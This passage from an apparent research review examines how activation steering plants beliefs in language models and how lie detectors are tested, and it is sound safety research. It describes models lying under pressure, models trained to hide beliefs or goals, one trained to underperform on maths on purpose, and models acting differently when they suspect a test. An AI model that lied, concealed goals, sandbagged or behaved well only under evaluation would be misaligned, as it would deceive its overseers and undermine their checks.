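With the current on, the monkeys took the certain reward less often when the dots moved in the direction the stimulated neurons preferred and more often when the dots moved the other way, as if the motion itself had changed. They did not take it more often overall, as they would have if the current had only confused them. Across stimulation sites, the shift in their use of the certain reward correlated at 0.87 with the shift in their judgments of direction. A current about ten times stronger did impair their judgment and raised their use of the certain reward from 45% to 49% of trials, so the measure could detect a general loss of confidence.

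Fetsch and colleagues changed the evidence and let the monkeys form their own confidence from it. A similar test of a language model would edit activations that bear on whether its answer is right, then compare the change in its stated confidence and abstention with the effect of equivalent evidence in the prompt. The timing of the measurement could also matter. In a later experiment, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, suppressing neurons in the same region with light biased both choice and confidence, but only temporarily.

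### Abstention after a confidence edit

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. Without an edit, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest low-confidence edit raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence edit lowered it to 7.0%. The edits were at most 6% as long as a typical activation vector, far smaller than Miao and Ungar's.

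But the researchers made the vector by comparing two groups of questions, those where the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining and those where the gap was small. The vector therefore already contained the tendency to abstain. They attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers, but this explains little, because the model gives whichever option is most probable. The steering runs also did not measure stated confidence, so they cannot show whether it would have followed the edited signal.

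Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran a test closer to what is needed. He made a vector by comparing Gemma 4 31B's activations just after answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with a vector for token probability. He added the remaining vector when the model was later deciding whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Although the vector was made from stated numbers, a simple push towards higher or lower numbers would not explain its effect on this decision, which involved no number. The test covered 200 questions and one model.

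Kumaran argues that the underlying signal measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. In eight models, stated confidence predicted later abstention better than it predicted correctness. In Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer scored 0.94 at identifying answers the model would later withhold, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe for correct answers scored 0.66. The part of stated confidence that was unrelated to token probability still predicted abstention but not correctness.

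The results would look much the same if the signal were the model's actual, but mistaken, estimate of whether its answer is correct. A model that is wrongly sure of an answer will state high confidence and stick with the answer, but neither behavior will predict whether the answer is right. The results are therefore better evidence that the model uses the signal than that the signal is something other than an estimate of correctness.

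The signal stored at the line break also helps models judge their own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B judged whether its earlier answers were right. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject with a score of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for stated confidence and token probability together. When the researchers corrupted the answer's activations, the model recovered its ability to detect errors once they restored the line-break activation. The probe also weakly predicted which errors the model would correct, while stated confidence did not. Stated confidence therefore leaves out some of the information the model can use. However, all four of these studies led by Kumaran come from Google DeepMind,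 and much of their evidence comes from its own Gemma models.

### Doubt during reasoning

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studies three 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning. These models often propose an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and check it again, but in 84% to 89% of runs they never propose a different one.

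The researchers interrupted the reasoning after each proposed answer and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They made a vector from the activations for high and low ratings, then added it right after proposed answers without asking for a rating. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would signal backtracking by 36 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22. When they kept steering after an intermediate answer, the remaining reasoning was on average about 1,300 tokens shorter for high confidence and 2,500 tokens longer for low confidence across the three models, and accuracy changed little.

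A vector made by comparing final answers with intermediate ones affected backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did, but it moved Olmo's confidence rating over a range of only 1.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the confidence vector. The confidence vector therefore seems to affect something that influences both the rating and backtracking, while the other vector acts mostly on backtracking.

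One control counts against the idea that the confidence vector works by making the text sound sure or doubtful, which it might do because it also promotes words such as "flawless" in one direction and "questionable" in the other. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the model's proposed answer with a confidently worded version, the probability of backtracking hardly changed in two models and fell by about 6% in the third, while the vector reduced it by 48% to 71%. They caution that models may not naturally rely on this direction as strongly as the edits do. In one of the three models, the position of unedited activations along the direction did not correlate with whether the model stopped.

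### When the question changes the state

Numeric ratings of other states look less trustworthy. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations. They trained a probe for each state and applied it before and after the rating question.

The rating question moved the probe scores by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the model's last reply moved them just as far. Where ratings and probe scores were related, the scores before the rating question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the scores after it explained 13.6%. The second figure may be inflated, because the probe reads the same activation that produces the rating. The swaps at the line break showed that stated confidence depends on a state from before the request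 for a rating, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence of such a dependence for the four states they studied.

Adding a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, but the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the probes for the other three states in only 9. The steering results alone would have given a more favourable impression, since a happiness rating could respond to an edit for happiness and still be weak evidence of happiness in particular.

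A comparable control for confidence would be to steer a model along its confidence direction and ask it to rate something else from 0 to 9, such as the length of its answer. If that rating also rose, the edit might have changed how the model uses the scale rather than how confident it is.

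## Can planted beliefs tell a lie from a mistake?

A model that misreports a planted state may have no access to it, or it may have access and say something else. If an experimenter plants low confidence in an answer and the model says it is certain, either explanation is possible. To call the report dishonest, the experimenter needs to know what the model believed when it made the report.

### What counts as a lie

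A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. Deceiving someone, by contrast, means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that false statements made in jokes, fiction, role play and honest errors are not lies.

A lie can be true. Suppose Ana thinks the last bus leaves at ten and tells a rival it leaves at eleven, hoping he will miss it. If the timetable has changed and the bus does leave at eleven, her statement is true, but she still lied. A test that only compares answers with the facts would count Ana as honest and a model that sincerely repeats an error as a liar.

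Many definitions of lying also require the speaker to want the listener to accept the statement. Researchers who build lie detectors often drop this condition because intent is hard to establish. They instead look for any statement the model believes to be false, which can include lines it writes for a character.

### How MASK infers a belief

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 examples to test honesty separately from accuracy. Each example concerns a fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and direct, neutral questions about it.

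The model answers the pressure prompt once and the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the claim in each answer, and a program compares the claims. If a model puts the poverty rate at 11% when asked neutrally and at 4% in a press statement, MASK counts the statement as a lie. If it wrongly gives 4% in both settings, MASK counts the statement as honest but inaccurate. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK treats the model as having no belief. It doesn't count these cases, or evasive answers under pressure, as lies.

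*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of prompts that pressure a model to lie. Some push the model to deny a well-known fact or a fact given privately in its instructions. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation.

Among the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main list in early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models are now far behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of cases.

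Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the labels and suggests that the model could often report its own lies once the pressure was gone.

### What neutral questions leave uncertain

MASK assumes that the model answers neutral questions honestly and keeps the same belief under pressure. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence, but a prompt can change a belief in other ways. In one experiment in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google's Gemini was told in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different model, and kept to this identity under most questioning. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, its claim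 to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and masked expression. When asked directly, it rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users, and it often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking may have drawn attention to the artificial setting. But *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B also classify current safety tests as tests, without anyone asking the model.

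Experimenters could plant a belief they choose instead of inferring the model's belief from its answers to neutral questions. If they plant it with an activation edit, they can also keep applying the edit while the model is under pressure. The pressure prompt might still override the planted belief, and planting a belief doesn't stop the model from treating the conversation as fiction.

### Four cases

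Suppose a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and a copy of it has a planted belief that the capital is Sydney. An experimenter offers each model a reward for giving a particular answer. The table is for the case where both models give the rewarded answer.

| Belief | Rewarded answer | Is the answer true? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
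| Sydney (planted) | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney (planted) | Canberra | Yes | Yes |

When the reward is for "Sydney", the two models read the same prompt and give the same answer, but only the unedited model lies. A detector can't tell the lie from the mistake using the transcript alone, so it has to use information from inside the model.

The design also exposes two shortcuts a detector could take. One that responds to false statements would flag both "Sydney" answers, and one that responds to traces of the edit would flag both answers from the edited model. Each would be right in only half the cases.

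A detector could still get all four right by responding to conflict between the reward and the belief. To rule this out, the experimenter needs runs in which the model answers according to its belief despite the reward, since these involve conflict but no lie. The experimenter also needs to check that the edited model still believes Sydney is the capital when it answers "Canberra", because it may have returned to its old belief and answered sincerely.

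### How researchers train lie detectors

Most lie detectors are probes. Researchers collect a model's activations from honest and dishonest answers, train a classifier to separate them, and choose a score above which an answer is flagged as dishonest. They then test the classifier on kinds of lies that were not in its training data.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used lie-detection probe on the same factual statements placed after instructions to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports an error in how the released code set the threshold for flagging an answer. The code used scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges an answer by its average score. Correcting the error reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96%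 to 73.2%.

For another of their probes, Cooney and colleagues ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read its activations at the word "yes" or "no". The training data include honest answers, lies that the model then admits and lies that it then denies. Because a "no" can follow either an honest answer or a lie, the probe cannot rely on that word alone.

Detectors can still learn the wrong thing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions in their normal role and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a detector could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

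In another of their tests, the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the detector compares "(13)" with "[11]". The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that the detector ranks a true answer as more truthful than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means it tends to rank the false answer higher.

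| Detector | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's training data included examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so the probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its score with the same character prompt is better evidence.

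But von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. They also left out questions that the model got wrong in its normal role. The model's normal beliefs therefore always matched the truth in their data, so the new probe could be detecting false statements rather than lies.

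### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers also train models to hide something and check whether detectors flag it. The test works only if the model believes what it hides. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

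They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning. One type learned to assume the user is a woman. When asked about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that it knows she is female, then replies that it has no information. To test whether the belief had spread beyond the training examples, the researchers gave it tasks such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B, including one trained to assume the user is a man, used the trained gender in 78% of such cases.

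Existing detectors did badly on these models. Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The honest-and-dishonest-instruction probe had a median score of 0.85 on lies that the models had been prompted to tell, but only 0.52 on the trained models. The follow-up probe's median fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

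Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 conversations, many of which ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to this question could each be honest or dishonest, in all four combinations.

In one comparison, two models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, even though the conversations had the same structure and left out the models' reasoning. On five of the eight models, the probe scored a lie higher than an honest denial in 90.4% to 99.7% of pairs. These lies were probably easier to detect than average, because the researchers kept only those that showed up in the models' reasoning.

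Self-reports were about as informative as the probe. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the model's probability of admitting it had been untruthful with its probability of denying it. This measure had a median score of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the probe. A model can therefore deny lying even as its probabilities shift towards an admission.

The hardest case was a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose, where the probe scored 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when they asked. They also found that the score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so their argument doesn't rest on the low score alone, which would make it circular.

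Their own model had learned to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers, but not to free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model does not hold a belief in the goal when it is in its role with free users. If so, a belief planted in one role may be missing in another, and a denial would be a lie only in the first role.

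### Would a detector stay silent for a sincere falsehood?

The models with hidden goals cover only part of the four-case design. When a model honestly denies a goal it lacks, the denial is both sincere and true. The remaining test is a sincere falsehood, such as a model answering "Sydney" because it believes Sydney is Australia's capital. A lie detector should not flag that answer, but it should flag "Canberra" when the same model says it for a reward.

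SDF, which implants facts by training a model on documents that assume them, could supply such cases. It changes what the model says in its normal role, so a sincere answer would count as honest under both von Klinski and colleagues' definition and the ordinary one. Plausible facts would work best. When Slocum and colleagues implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge, the models often rejected them under scrutiny, so an alarm on such a claim might be correctly detecting leftover disbelief.

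No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a trained lie detector on a model both when it sincerely repeats an implanted falsehood and when it lies about it. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test with truth probes, which usually classified implanted facts as true. But the probes they trained specifically to find differences between implanted and genuine facts caught most of the implanted falsehoods, so a lie detector could also mistake a sincerely repeated falsehood for a lie.

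Sutradhar and Roger ran another partial test by also using their Jacobian lens to count falsity words while Qwen3-8B was answering. The count stayed low when a model trained on one false fact asserted that fact, and rose for false facts it had not learned. They had to feed the model answers written by a different model for the unlearned facts, because it would not normally assert them. The comparison therefore separates falsehoods the model accepted from those it rejected, but it doesn't test deliberate lying, because the model never chose to assert the rejected ones.

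The fourth case, a lie that happens to be true, has had even less attention. The closest examples are the models with a secret about gender. If nothing in the conversation reveals the user's gender, "I don't have any information about your gender" is arguably true, yet it contradicts what the model seems to believe. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe scored 81% and 83% on these models, lower than on most of the others. This might be because the denials are partly true, or because the models hold the belief weakly.

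### Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

Some experiments try to change a model's beliefs about its own situation. If a model behaves well only because it believes someone is testing it, making it believe it is talking to a real user could reveal how it would otherwise behave.

Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model to add type hints, which label the kinds of data a program uses, when it wrote Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. They also taught it that a certain cue always meant a test. When they added a steering vector that contrasted ordinary use with testing, the model behaved more as it did in ordinary use, even when the cue was present.

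The vector came from the original model, before it learned to leave out type hints, so the vector could not simply contain an instruction to leave them out. This suggests that the edit acted on something earlier in the process, perhaps the model's estimate of whether it was in a test. The edit could also have weakened the link between the cue and the habit without changing that estimate. Whether the model writes type hints is not enough to show which explanation is right.

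In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured how such steering changes what models say. They made vectors from the 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had used, which contrast phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They added these vectors while four models answered MASK prompts, at strengths up to the length of an average activation. Another model rated each answer from 0 (no sign that the model thought it was being tested) to 3 (the model changed its strategy because of this).

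Steering towards testing raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and 0.2 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Results for Qwen3-32B were erratic, and many of its answers were empty. Steering the other way, as Hua and colleagues had done, did not consistently lower the rating. The rating had little room to fall, since at least 93.9% of unsteered answers from each model tested already scored 0.

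These statements are weak evidence of a changed belief, because a vector made from prompts about evaluators may only make a model more likely to mention evaluation. Silence is not good evidence that a model suspects nothing, since models can act on a suspicion they never state. Heidari and colleagues did not score the answers to the MASK prompts for honesty, so nobody knows whether lying changed along with the statements about testing.

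It would be hard to predict whether a model would behave better or worse if it believed it was in a test. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they see no real consequences, so this belief could make their behaviour worse.

The edit may change more than the model's belief about being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering with features related to scheming. One explanation is that a more sycophantic model also looks harder for signs of what a researcher wants. If so, the edit could also change how sycophantic the model is, and either change could affect whether it lies.

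## What goes wrong when an edited state is unlike any the model reaches on its own?

Experimenters plant states in a model to learn how it reports the states it reaches on its own. If a planted state is too unlike those, the test can mislead in two ways. The model may report the state correctly only because it detected something unusual, which doesn't show that it can report an ordinary belief. Or the edit may damage the processing the model needs to make a report, so that it fails to report the planted state even though it might be able to report an ordinary belief.

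Earlier results fit both worries. Several models detected injections far more often than they named what was injected, as they would if they had the general sensitivity to irregularity that Singh and colleagues describe. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing Gemma's refusal direction greatly increased detection, so its earlier denials did not mean that it had registered nothing.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting. By its criteria, a model that detects a change in its own activations is introspecting if its report depends on the change and doesn't directly translate the change into an answer. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but a model could meet those criteria for edits without having access to its natural beliefs, which are not anomalies.

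### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt could produce. The possible prompts can be listed one by one, and each gives a single activation at a given layer and position. These activations are separate points in a continuous space, so a point shifted by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers steering vectors made by subtracting one average activation from another, under assumptions that ordinary models meet.

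Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that reproduce a given activation, using three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their method tries every token at each position until one matches. It recovered the original prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they accepted the nearest token instead of an exact match, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

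In another test, they removed a model's refusals by putting up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests in the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model complied much more often, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering.

However, requiring an edited activation to exactly match one produced by a prompt is too strict for a planted-belief test. Adding random noise of one part in a billion would also produce an activation that matches no prompt, but would probably change nothing that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

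### Measuring how unnatural an edit is

The simplest measure is the edit's size. The raw strength α is a poor guide because activations vary widely in length across layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of the current activation's length. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer, to work.

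Adding a vector of equal length at right angles to an activation makes the activation 41% longer. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the lengths of unedited activations in Llama 3.1 8B and found that, beyond the first three layers, their standard deviation was 1.7% to 8% of the average. A 41% increase in these later layers is therefore at least five standard deviations.

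Comparing an edit with the natural variation among activations is more informative. Kumaran and colleagues did this for their edits to confidence in Gemma 3. The edits changed an activation's length by at most 10%, about as much as natural activations at the same position differ. Edited activations also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. But 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. The published bound therefore does not quite show that every edit stayed in the normal range.

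Other measures compare whole sets of activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. The paper tests three common kinds of intervention, including one that adds the difference between two average activations. All three put the edited activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

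Luo and colleagues trained a separate model on a billion natural activations. This model can make an edited activation more like natural ones by adding noise and then removing it in steps. Doing so made steered text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept, which suggests that some of the damage from steering came from making activations unlike natural ones. But the model processes one token's activation at a time, so it cannot detect whether an ordinary activation is out of place after a particular prompt.

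Experimenters can also measure the perplexity of the edited model's text (how improbable the text is according to a language model) or the model's scores on general tests. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that rotating an activation by a large angle could sharply raise perplexity and harm the model's abilities, even when the activation's length stayed the same. Allowing a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8.

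In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), models answered questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Steering activations in a straight line between two days produced answers unlike the models' usual ones, while steering along a curve fitted to natural activations produced more natural answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a score called naturalness energy, which adds up how far the outputs stray from plausible ones along the steering path.

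### Whether later layers look normal

Fluent text does not prove that the edited state was natural, because later layers may have corrected it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared natural activations with synthetic ones drawn at random with the same averages and correlations. Natural activations usually grow a little as they pass through a few layers, whereas synthetic ones often shrink. In three models, this difference at the best layer separated the two with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance.

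As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth came to resemble that of natural ones. Activations checked many layers after an edit could therefore look normal, whether the model had repaired the disturbance and kept the planted content or had removed both.

Finlayson and colleagues also found evidence that steering can move activations into regions the model reaches on its own. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers fell into separate regions along the refusal direction. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

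### A normal length in an abnormal place

Suppose activations have two entries. Prompts about rainy days give activations within 0.5 of (3, 4), and prompts about dry days give activations within 0.5 of (−3, −4). An experimenter believes that the first entry represents the weather and copies that entry from a rainy run into a dry one. The dry activation (−3, −4) becomes (3, −4).

Suppose also that a unit in the next layer computes max(0, first entry − second entry − 2).

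| Check | Natural activations | Edited activation | Does it look normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 5 | 5 | Yes |
| First entry | Near −3 or 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Second entry | Near −4 or 4 | −4 | Yes |
| Size of the change | 10 between dry and rainy | 6 | Yes |
| Distance from the nearest natural centre | At most 0.5 | 6 | No |
| Output of the next layer's unit | Always 0 | 5 | No |

The edit passes every check on size, but it produces a combination of entries that never occurs naturally, and this combination activates a unit that is otherwise inactive. If that unit promotes the word "rain", the model will correctly report rain, but through a pathway it never uses to report rain without an edit. If the unit disrupts the reply instead, the model will seem unable to report the weather.

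Grant and colleagues proved that repeatedly swapping single entries between natural activations will produce some states outside the region natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the region is a circle of radius r, a swap can produce a state as far as 1.41r from the centre.

### The interpretability illusion

Swapping a single entry is a simple form of subspace patching. In the general form, the experimenter picks any direction, measures how far an activation from another run extends along it, and gives the current activation the same value along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the answer can change as intended even when the direction does not carry the relevant information. They used the term "interpretability illusion" for the mistaken conclusion that it does.

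Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The unit h₁ varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from a run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ along this direction only because of h₁, but the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although h₃ still holds 1.

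Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, then say that John gave something away. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". They trained a direction in one feed-forward module to carry the order of the names. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole module slightly increased that preference. When they left out the part of the direction that was disconnected from the output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

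A direction trained in the residual stream did much better on the same check. Its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and anything above 100% means the average preference switched to the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider residual-stream patches less prone to the illusion. This is mildly reassuring for planted-belief tests, most of which edit the residual stream.

They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style weight edit. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why other researchers successfully edited facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

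### The reply, and a distinction between harmless and harmful changes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the check also classifies directions that everyone accepts as illusions. In the small network, h₃ is clearly the right unit to patch, and patching it from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5. But part of the h₃ direction cancels out in the output, and without that part the patch gives only 1.8, so the check classifies h₃ as an illusion too. Wu and colleagues see such cases as a normal part of how networks represent information. They also point out that the trained direction in GPT-2's feed-forward module changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

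The objection weakens the check, but the two patches still aren't equivalent. Both produce states that no input produces. Patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), whereas h₁ and h₃ are always equal in natural runs. This mismatch is harmless because nothing downstream uses h₁. In (3, 2, 1), however, the output depends on h₂, which is never active in natural runs.

Grant and colleagues also argue that a departure from natural activations is harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, but can be harmful if it activates hidden pathways. In a small network they built, adding the difference between two class averages changed the classification as intended, but in one of two cases it did so through a unit that no natural example of the target class activates. Researchers make most steering vectors with this method.

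The same edit could also have the intended effect in one context and produce a third, unintended classification in another, which testing on a few prompts might miss. Grant and colleagues used a training penalty to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, but they have no general way to tell which departures from natural activations are harmful. Their examples of hidden pathways also come from networks they designed by hand.

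*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared the effect of directions trained to change the answer with the effect of copying in the whole activation from a real run. The trained directions often had a larger effect. For small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training, which usually rewards ever larger effects. Most of it disappeared when they rewarded matching the natural effect instead. They tested this in fourteen models at the last activation before the output. At earlier layers, the usual method also found effects at places where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

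For a planted belief, researchers would compare the edited run with one in which the model reached the belief by reading. If the edit changes the answer more than copying the whole activation from the reading run does, the extra effect is little evidence about the natural state. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested, which were far above natural size, fail this comparison.

### Models that correct themselves while they write

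An edit's effect may also fail to last because the model counteracts it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one reply, Llama 3.3 70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to the physics of light.

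Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in fewer than 1% of replies. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

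In such a restart, the model seems to react mostly to its own text rather than report the injected state. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the same test. A report based on such text would fail Lindsey's internality criterion. The recovery after a restart is harder to explain, because on-topic text that the researchers supplied accounted for only about half of the improvement that followed a natural correction.

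In a planted-belief test, the model may start its reply from the planted belief but no longer hold it halfway through. If experimenters ask for a self-report at the end, they would need to check again that the belief is still present.

### A direction that raised belief in almost everything

A direction can also be too general to plant the intended belief. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering a model to claim consciousness raised its average ratings on survey items about values, feelings, religion, hope and freedom. In November 2026, Ruijia Guan tried to use the same method in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, a study of how models weigh testimony about natural and spiritual causes.

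The vector also moved ratings of false claims unrelated to minds. In Qwen3.5-9B, ratings shifted by 3.4 points for these claims and 3.5 for mental attributes, on a scale from 0 to 9. The model's accuracy on general knowledge did not change, so a test of ability alone would not have revealed the problem.

Guan also steered Llama-3.1-8B while it judged explanations of events in an invented village, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens or burial-ground spirits. Adding the vector raised belief in natural explanations by 22 points on a 100-point scale and in spiritual explanations by 38. A third of the replies never reached a final answer.

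The rise in both kinds of explanation suggests a broader tendency to agree. If only the spiritual explanations had been measured, the edit would have looked like a large, successful change of belief. The averages also leave out the runs the edit disrupted most, because the model did not finish its replies in those runs. Guan thinks a cleaner test would use a vector that excludes general agreement with claims about oneself, an edit strength at which the model can finish long answers, and claims whose initial ratings are not near zero.

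### How well the remedies work

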